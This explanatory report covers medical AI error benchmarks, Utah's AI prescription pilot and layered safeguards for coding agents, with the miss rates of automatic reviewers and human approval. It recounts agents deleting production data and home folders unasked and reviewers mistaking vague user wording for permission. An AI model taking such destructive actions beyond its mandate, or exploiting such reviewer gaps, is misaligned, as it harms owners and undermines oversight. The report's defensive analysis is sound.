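In one case, the danger lay in continuing treatment. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, suggested giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

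NOHARM's overall score gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, compared with four times in Rabanser and colleagues' safety score for agents. Neither ratio measures how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. Wu and colleagues chose NOHARM's 24-to-1 ratio partly because it kept the systems' ranking stable.

Wu and colleagues stress that the harm rates don't measure injury to real patients. The cases had already puzzled a doctor, and the strict grader often recorded an omission when a system implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a clinician might add without being told. But a clinician who treated the advice as complete would skip those steps too, and all three physicians agreed that omitting some of them was severe.

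Wu and colleagues updated the paper with tests from May and June 2026, which include GPT-5.5 but predate GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can add newer systems to a public leaderboard. Error rates vary widely among the models already tested, which suggests that severe errors can become much rarer. Still, if a system makes a potentially severe error in 2.9% of such cases, a clinic that followed it in 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of at least one such error.

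### Patients who ask an AI directly

A clinician who reads an AI system's advice may notice what it left out, but patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician checking it. The most serious omissions are likely in triage, the decision about how urgently somebody needs care. If a chatbot tells a man with a heart attack to rest and see his doctor next week, no hospital will know that he needed an ambulance.

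In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a San Francisco physician who also worked on NOHARM, advises patients not to use publicly available language models for diagnosis or triage at present. He was commenting on recent research, including a 2026 randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues that tested language models as medical assistants for the public. He argues that clinicians are still better at real triage because they have learned to diagnose from disorganized, incomplete accounts.

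This difficulty limits how far the MAI-DxO results apply to patients at home. The model that held the case file answered in clinical language and gave accurate findings when the system asked for them. A frightened patient may forget to mention a symptom or not know that it matters. A system could therefore diagnose very well from good information and still miss an emergency in a real conversation.

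*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found unsafe responses in 5% to 13% of cases. Current models are far more capable than the ones tested, so those percentages are a poor guide to what a patient would get today. Ranji also expects models to keep improving, but thinks the real test will be how they perform in actual triage.

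### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. It was the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

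The AI system in Utah's prescribing pilot can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It can't start a new treatment. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in *JAMA Health Forum*.

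The pilot excludes high-risk drugs, which techdatorom's *utah becomes first state to pilot ai for prescription renewals* (2026), a report from a little-known website, lists as controlled substances, pain drugs, injectable drugs and treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Before approving a renewal, the system verifies the patient's identity and checks whether the drug might now be unsafe. It passes uncertain cases to a human clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

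Approving and refusing a renewal both carry risk. If the system renews a blood pressure drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, the drug may do harm. If it wrongly refuses, the patient may go untreated and have a stroke. Excluding dangerous drugs and limiting renewals to 90 days reduce the harm from a wrong approval. The harm from a wrong refusal depends on how quickly a physician takes over.

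The agreement for Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah requires physicians to review the system's output for the first 250 patients. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians were still checking the decisions when those results came out in May, so the results don't show how the system performs without supervision.

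The 91% figure is another average. It counts a disagreement the same way whether the physician wanted a routine blood test first or would have stopped a dangerous prescription. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they may have agreed more readily because they were judging a recommendation instead of making their own decision. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review, which could address the conflict of interest. It could also address the bias toward agreement if its physicians decide each case before seeing the system's answer.

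A sample of 250 patients is also too small to rule out rare but dangerous errors. Even if the physicians had found no dangerous renewals, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.2%, or 12,000 per million renewals. The review can detect a system that is often wrong, but most of the evidence about rare errors must come from later use. If nobody is checking individual renewals by then, the state will need to track which patients later become ill.

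Some errors may come from missing information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. Without the record, a system may not learn about a test result that the patient has forgotten. But the memorandum also compares the pilot with ordinary American practice, because a proposed rule should be judged partly by how much information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

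The physicians and other clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about the pilot in April, three months after it started.

Utah's agreement relaxes state rules, but it can't change federal law on medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. Software that replaces the professional's judgment doesn't qualify for this exemption.

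The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has nevertheless authorized autonomous systems for narrow tasks. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The system checks only for that disease, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist. A general system that chooses among thousands of treatments would be much harder to test. Wu and colleagues suggest that measurements of harm like theirs could become a standard part of clearing software that supports clinical decisions.

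### The case for using these systems

Clinicians also make severe errors, so refusing to use a better system can lead to deaths. If the *Science* results for typical emergency cases held in a real hospital, generalist physicians would misdiagnose about 530 of every 1,000 such patients, and MAI-DxO would misdiagnose about 200. Without the system, there would be about 330 more misdiagnoses, and the patients who suffered from them would never know that the hospital could have prevented them.

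A study of real emergency patients found that an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosis, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model worked only from text, whereas doctors also have to interpret images, sounds and a patient's manner. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, was also a senior author of the NOHARM paper. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a system can outperform doctors on average and still make severe errors often enough to matter.

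One compromise is to let physicians decide with advice from AI. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American generalists, who each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with only conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 as well, and two with any resources they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone.

The difference in real care may be smaller than that gap. The grader rewarded plans that spelled out every step, and a busy physician may not write down advice that they would give the patient in person. But much of the gap came from good advice that physicians received and did not use. If they had included every recommendation that GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's plans.

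Deployment is easiest to justify where patients would otherwise get no care. In a town with no specialist, the alternative to a system that makes severe errors in 3% of cases may be months of waiting, and NOHARM's figure for inaction shows how dangerous waiting can be. The same system would be harder to justify in a hospital where a specialist could see the patient that afternoon.

### How an AI system's errors differ from a doctor's

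An AI system with a lower error rate than doctors can still harm patients whom doctors would have treated correctly. Suppose doctors would seriously harm 50 of 1,000 patients and an AI system would harm 30, with only 10 patients in both groups. Replacing the doctors would spare 40 patients and harm 20 others. If the doctors and the system each caught the other's errors, only the 10 patients in both groups would be harmed.

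In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and the physicians made partly different errors, and each suggested appropriate actions that the other had missed. This is a good reason to combine the two, provided that each can identify the other's correct suggestions.

Omissions are hard to notice because a plan that lacks a vital test can look as complete as one that includes it. A wrong drug, by contrast, appears in the plan, where a physician or pharmacist may question it. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, so most did not question it at length.

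Physicians can become less likely to catch an AI system's errors as the system improves. If a system makes a severe error in 3 of 100 cases, a physician who checks every answer carefully will usually find nothing wrong, and may start checking less. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily automation bias. Human errors can also go unnoticed for years, but colleagues often know which doctor tends to rush or which diagnoses a junior doctor finds hard. They have had less time to learn a new model's weaknesses, and an update may change those weaknesses.

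An AI system can also repeat one error in every clinic that uses it. Suppose there are 100 rare conditions, each with 100 patients. If one doctor in 100 mishandles any given condition, about one patient with each condition is harmed, or about 100 in total. An AI system that handles 99 conditions perfectly and always mishandles the last one also harms 100 patients, but all of them have the same condition. A patient who doubts a doctor's advice can see another doctor, who will probably get it right, but if every clinic uses the same AI system, the second opinion will be wrong too.

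An error that an AI system repeats at many clinics is easier to spot than many unrelated errors, if somebody compares the clinics' records. The developer can then correct the system everywhere with one update, which is much faster than retraining thousands of doctors, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

Using a different model for the second opinion helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues found that having one company's model review advice from another company's model raised the score by 2.6 percentage points more than having a model review its own advice. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the difference between the models.

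*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4 (worst), contains examples where a second model would have helped and examples where it wouldn't have. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behavior such as drug use less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. In another, where the patient needed prompt treatment, all six models scored 2 or 3.

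## Safeguards that limit what one bad action can do

A second opinion on a treatment comes just before someone acts on it. The owner of an AI agent can also limit what the agent can access beforehand and keep a way to undo its mistakes afterward. These two measures don't stop the agent from making mistakes, but they make lasting damage less likely.

### Before the action: what the agent can reach

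The blast radius of an action is everything it can damage with the permissions it has. An owner can shrink it by giving the agent a credential that covers only its task, such as a read-only one for an agent that reports sales figures. This limit stays in force throughout a long session, whereas a written instruction can be lost. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports about coding agents that misused files or had flaws that could let them do so. In 28 of the reports, the program running the model had shortened a long conversation and dropped an instruction from the model's input.

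Narrow permissions don't prevent mistakes within the task. An agent that removes duplicate customer records needs permission to delete customers, so it can delete the wrong ones. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the agent's project in 42% of the reports where they could tell how far the harm reached. Confining the agent to its project would have done little to prevent the harm in the other 58%.

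Using separate databases and credentials for testing and live use prevents mistakes in one from affecting the other. SaaStr's project on Replit lacked this separation when an AI agent deleted its data in July 2025. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database during development, and the firm had never imagined that development and live use shared the same database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", The Stack reported, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that it also promised staging environments and compensation for Lemkin. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now gets its own production database, but users with an older type of development database have to turn this on themselves.

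Separate databases alone would not have protected Bruno Lemos's data, because the test settings pointed to the live database. A password that worked only on the test database might have, since the live one would have rejected it. Separation also fails if a production token is left in a file, as at PocketOS. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available only while it prepares the agent's workspace, then removes them before the agent starts.

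A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when the user's own account could delete everything. By default, Codex on a personal computer can write only inside the active project folder and has no network access, so a command to delete the home folder should fail. But programs often have good reason to use files outside the project folder, and sandboxes have blocked builds and tests that developers needed to run. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 reports to sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent harm.

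When a sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, two had a sandbox on by default with this fallback, three left the sandbox off until the user turned it on, and one had no sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that require the sandbox for the company's own staff and that individual users cannot override.

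### At the action: previews and human approval

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had listed the files its cleanup commands were about to delete, the list would have contained people's documents and photographs instead of temporary files. A person or program still has to read the list, and many commands have no dry-run option.

Railway similarly collects a customer's changes to a project in a list and applies none of them until the customer approves. Abdelwahab concedes that this did not help PocketOS, because the agent sent its request straight to the API, where the approval step did not apply.

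Most of OpenAI's changes after the GPT-5.6 deletions are safeguards of this kind. In a July statement quoted by Slashdot, Sottiaux promised new standing instructions for the model, more guidance toward safer permission settings and extra safeguards in the surrounding program. By August, Codex was checking the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence. OpenAI had also by then told the agent not to reuse system variables such as HOME, according to Daily News.

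Checking a command's target is better than checking its wording, because a command that deletes a home folder by mistake can look exactly like a harmless cleanup. Zhong and colleagues linked 52 of their reports to filters that judged commands by their text rather than their effects.

Asking a person to confirm an action can catch mistakes that no program would recognize, because only the user knows which three virtual machines they meant. The main weakness of human confirmation is approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were not agreeing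 to everything.

Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate shows little about whether people would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

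These testers had less to lose than developers protecting their own databases, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making automatic review the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is more informative because the testers had no personal stake throughout, although paid testers may also tire sooner than developers would.

Users can reduce the number of approval requests by setting rules in advance, but this doesn't necessarily make them safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and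 reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than participants who judged each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had explicitly approved 133. In this short test, participants who judged each action did about as well as the automatic reviewer, which suggests that human approval works better when there are few requests.

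Clearer approval requests might also help. Most show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that requests show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings where recovery would be hard. It also warns against tools that learn from past approvals, because users may have approved something out of fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

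Since the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon has required peer review for production access, which involves a second person. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The wording could also mean that a colleague approves an engineer's access but not each change. In that case, an agent working with approved access could still choose to delete and rebuild a live environment.

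### Automatic review of risky commands

An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the program allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders only those.

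Codex's version, Auto-review, judges only actions that need approval, such as those outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. After those blocks, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

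A reviewer can err by missing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized, and false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic dangerous cases because real ones were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but what the agent was allowed to act on was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that study's results.

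| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first check only | Anthropic's real actions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both checks | Anthropic's real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode | Outside test with ambiguous limits | 81% | 19.8% |
| Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's synthetic cases and real requests | 9.7% | No more than about 0.9% |

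The last figure is an upper limit because it counts every request the reviewer refused, and some refusals may have been correct.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes hasn't given it permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

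The outside test was designed to test this weakness, which explains much of the difference between 17% and 81%. Some of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the reviewer. But the reviewer also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions that reached it. An owner who gives vague instructions should therefore expect a miss rate far above Anthropic's figure.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a reviewer with a low false alarm rate blocks far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 in 100,000 actions is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 17% of those and blocks 0.4% of the rest. It will then block about 480 harmless actions for every dangerous one it catches. If each block stopped work until a person responded, users would soon learn to override them. In Claude Code and Codex, the reviewer instead gives its reason to the agent, which can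 look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code brings in the user and Codex stops the current round of work.

The same arithmetic makes another of Anthropic's figures hard to interpret. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so most of Gusto's refusals could have been false alarms.

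Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer is no guarantee and doesn't check actions the sandbox already permits.

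### After the action: delayed deletion, rollback and backups

Delayed deletion hides data from users at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Within about a week of the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour waiting period to deletions made through its API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting backups too. These delays would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, because Crane knew about the deletion within minutes.

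Other providers allow longer recovery periods. The image-recognition company Roboflow keeps deleted projects for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, but users can also empty the trash immediately. An agent with that permission could still permanently erase a project, so it's safer to reserve the permission for people.

Delayed deletion works only if somebody notices in time, and it doesn't cover data that an agent overwrites. Zhong and colleagues found that overwriting and other harmful changes to files made up 44% of the cases they studied, compared with 39% for deletions. In 10% of the cases where they could tell when the user noticed the damage, the user noticed only later.

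A rollback can reverse both kinds of damage by returning a whole project to an earlier state. After the SaaStr accident, Replit promoted a system that saves such states automatically, according to Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. But a rollback also removes good work. On Replit, it discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits.

Zhong and colleagues built a more selective system, YoloFS, which keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. It also records the effect of each command, so the agent can see what it has changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden harmful side effect. In the other three, the agent took the change to be part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as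 often as before, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS protects files on the computer where it runs, so it would not have helped with a database at a cloud provider.

Backups are the last resort, and many users lack good ones. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report a disaster than a quick repair, so the share of permanent losses is probably lower in ordinary use.

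A recent backup may still fail if nobody has tested restoring it. It must also be stored where the agent's credential doesn't give access to it, like the offsite copies that saved PocketOS's data.

### How the layers combine

Suppose 1 task in 10,000 leads to a destructive attempt, a reviewer misses 10% of those attempts, and recovery fails 5% of the time. Over a million tasks, the expected number of permanent losses (the average if many owners did the same) is

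1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The agent makes about 100 attempts. Ten get past the reviewer, and on average 0.5 of those cause permanent loss, so the chance of at least one permanent loss is about 39%. If the same credential can delete both the data and the backups, recovery no longer helps, and all ten cause permanent loss.

The table compares other combinations, using miss rates from Anthropic's studies in two of the rows.

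| Reviewer | Backups | Expected permanent losses per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% | Separate credential | 0.5 |
| Misses 17%, like auto mode in Anthropic's test | Separate credential | 0.85 |
| Misses 86%, like the paid testers | Separate credential | 4.3 |
| Misses 10% | Same credential | 10 |
| None | Separate credential | 5 |
| None | Same credential | 100 |

In this example, an owner with inattentive reviewers and separate backups does better than one with a good reviewer and a shared credential. An owner also has to change the credential only once, while a reviewer has to stay alert through a million tasks.

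The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an action the reviewer misses is no harder to reverse than any other. In practice it may be harder, because a reviewer can easily miss an action that looks routine, and for the same reason the owner may not notice the damage until the backups have expired. If recovery fails for 25% of the actions that get past review, the expected number of losses rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

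Adding a second reviewer can do little good if it mostly catches what the first already catches. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode, the automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused about 15% of those (137), but only about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (six). Combining the two would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

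A configuration mistake can also disable two layers at once. If an agent does 5% of its tasks with a credential that reaches both the data and the backups, the expected number of losses nearly doubles, to about 0.98. The owner may believe the backups are separate and so have no reason to check until they are gone.

### What the safeguards cost

People turn off safeguards that slow them down. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests disabled, and 62% of users have at some point disabled either all permission requests or those for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with the name of a common programming language, which covers almost anything an agent might do.

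If a quarter of tasks skip review, the reviewer in the earlier calculation catches no attempts in those tasks and still misses 10% of attempts in the rest. The overall miss rate is then 32.5%, and the expected number of permanent losses more than triples, to about 1.6. A reviewer that misses 20% of attempts but is tolerable enough for everyone to leave on would reduce the expected losses to 1.0.

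According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial products tend to give users either many approval requests or an automatic reviewer they have little control over. A well-chosen sandbox reduces the need for both, because commands that can do little harm don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that Anthropic has reported 84% fewer approval requests in Claude Code with sandboxing. If too many harmless actions still need review, OpenAI recommends adding the specific folders an agent needs to the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more permissive.

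Better design doesn't remove all the work and expense of these safeguards. Somebody has to set up separate credentials and practice restoring backups. Peer review takes a colleague's time, and delayed deletion means paying to store data that nobody wants. The delay may also be inconvenient for a firm that must erase a customer's personal data promptly.

### Actions that no backup can undo

Sandboxes and separate backups would nearly solve the problem if agents only edited files. When an agent can change only a copy of a project, the owner can discard the copy if the agent ruins it. But many agents are useful because they affect people and systems outside the sandbox, and restoring the owner's data doesn't reverse those effects.

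These effects include disclosures as well as sent emails. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17% of the cases in Zhong and colleagues' study. Unlike a patient's medical history, a leaked password can be replaced, though perhaps not before somebody has used it. If an agent's mistake leads a nurse to give the wrong dose, the hospital can correct the record in seconds, but the drug is still in the patient's body. Some drugs have antidotes, and a nurse can stop an infusion partway through, but only if somebody notices in time.

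For such actions, recovery fails every time. The earlier calculation then gives ten permanent harms per million tasks, even with perfect backups. To bring that back down to 0.5 per million, the reviewer would have to miss no more than 0.5% of dangerous actions, and the lowest miss rate in any of the tests above was 6.6%.

Owners can sometimes make a mistake recoverable by delaying the action, as with payments. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a company can require approval for messages to more than a few customers. A delay is less useful in a medical emergency, when a late dose may be as harmful as a wrong one. A hospital can set an infusion pump to block any dose above a fixed maximum, much like a payment cap, but a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient.

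## Deciding what failure rate is tolerable and who answers for it

Safeguards leave some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Engineers in aviation and industrial safety have done this for decades by tying the permitted failure rate to the harm a failure would do.

### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators sort an aircraft's possible failures by severity and set a lower permitted rate for the worse ones.

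| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Safety margins shrink noticeably, or the crew has much more to do | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulators explain in their guidance how they set the one-in-a-billion target. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, such as a total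 loss of flight controls, not to the whole aircraft.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A worse hazard requires a higher level. Each level sets a failure limit that depends on how often the system is needed. For an emergency shutdown valve that a plant needs at most once a year, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed. For a system in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

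| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

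The columns roughly agree for a system that a plant needs once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure per year is close to 1 in 100 million per hour. But the numbers in the columns differ by a factor of about 10,000, so a SIL figure means little without its unit. For example, Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a probability below 1 in 100,000, which matches neither column.

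An automatic reviewer that blocks an agent's dangerous commands does a job somewhat like the shutdown valve's. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, too many even for SIL 1. Codex's Auto-review missed 9.7% and would barely qualify for SIL 1 on that figure alone.

### Why the targets don't transfer directly

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet work for AI agents. Engineers haven't agreed whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. An agent may also encounter any website, tool or request, so nobody knows in advance what conditions it will face, and the software and data around it keep changing.

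The aviation target also requires engineers to know what the possible failures are, because they have to divide an allowance among 100 of them. Few people would have listed mistaking the home folder for a temporary one before GPT-5.6 Sol did it. If an agent had 1,000 unlisted ways to destroy data and each met the one-in-a-billion target, the combined rate could still be one in a million.

These industries also don't expect anyone to confirm such rates for software by testing it. The SIL rates apply mainly to hardware, which breaks at random. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter at higher levels. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, works similarly, and under it engineers must trace the code to written requirements. Nobody can trace a language model's behavior to requirements like this. A company that promised "aviation-grade"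 reliability for its agent would be claiming aviation's failure rate without having done the work that supports it.

The targets are easier to adapt to narrow jobs. Utah's prescription system can renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list, so its operators can list most of the ways it could fail and set a limit for each. For agents in general, Rabanser and colleagues recommend measuring what can be measured now while the theory develops. Software engineers likewise counted defects for years before they had good models of reliability.

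### More autonomy, stricter requirements

Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a person could reject a bad suggestion before it took effect, whereas an unattended agent's errors take effect immediately.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 of an agent's proposed database changes would destroy data. A developer uses it as an assistant, reviews 5,000 changes a year and catches nine in ten of the destructive ones. The firm can expect 0.25 losses a year, or about a 22% chance of at least one. The firm then lets the same agent work unattended. At 200 changes a day, it makes 73,000 a year and causes about 36 losses.

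To be as safe as before, the unattended agent would need a failure rate of 1 in 292,000, which is 146 times lower. A factor of ten makes up for the loss of the reviewer, and the rest makes up for the extra work. This assumes that the developer was paying attention. If the developer refused only 13.6% of dangerous changes, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the assistant would already be causing about two losses a year.

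The same researchers suggest that organizations require an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as aircraft must be certified before they enter service. These minimums can keep out an agent that often breaks rules or gives inconsistent results. But a pilot can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 292,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 876,000 changes without a failure, or 12 years at 200 changes a day.

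Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that developers can tune an agent to score well without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies may treat a passing score as sufficient reason to deploy. A firm that expands the agent's permissions gradually can rely less on the score. For example, it might let the agent archive records unattended but require approval for permanent deletions, which make up little of the work but account for most of the danger.

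### People make the same mistake

Skilled engineers deleted production databases long before AI agents existed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one such accident at GitLab.com, a service where programmers store and share code.

GitLab kept a live copy of its main database in case the main one failed. Heavy traffic made the copy fall behind, and engineers had to empty its data folder before rebuilding it. Late at night, after hours of trouble, an engineer ran the deletion on the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

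Nearly every backup then failed. The program meant to make daily copies had been stopping with an error because it was the wrong version, and the mail server had rejected its warning emails. GitLab had never turned on another kind of backup for its databases because it assumed the existing ones were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

About six hours before the deletion, an engineer happened to copy the live database into staging for an unrelated test. Without that copy, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data instead of six. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimated that it lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

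Another mistaken deletion had contributed to the heavy traffic. After a troll reported a GitLab employee for abuse, the company accidentally scheduled the employee's account for removal, and a background program was trying to delete everything connected with it.

The engineer's error closely resembles those of the agents that confused a live system with a test system or a home folder with a temporary one. It differs importantly from the PocketOS deletion because the engineer had good reason to delete something, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything.

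GitLab responded by changing the text on engineers' screens to show more clearly which machine they were using. It also started copying the database every hour and planned automatic tests of its backups. It did not forbid dangerous commands, since that would protect only against those commands. The measures it chose would work equally well against an agent's mistakes.

### What a fair comparison needs

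GitLab's accident shows that people make this error, but not how often. After the Kiro incident, Amazon said it had not seen evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Without published counts of the mistakes and the work done, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon compared the mistake rates with and without AI tools and found them similar, or never compared them.

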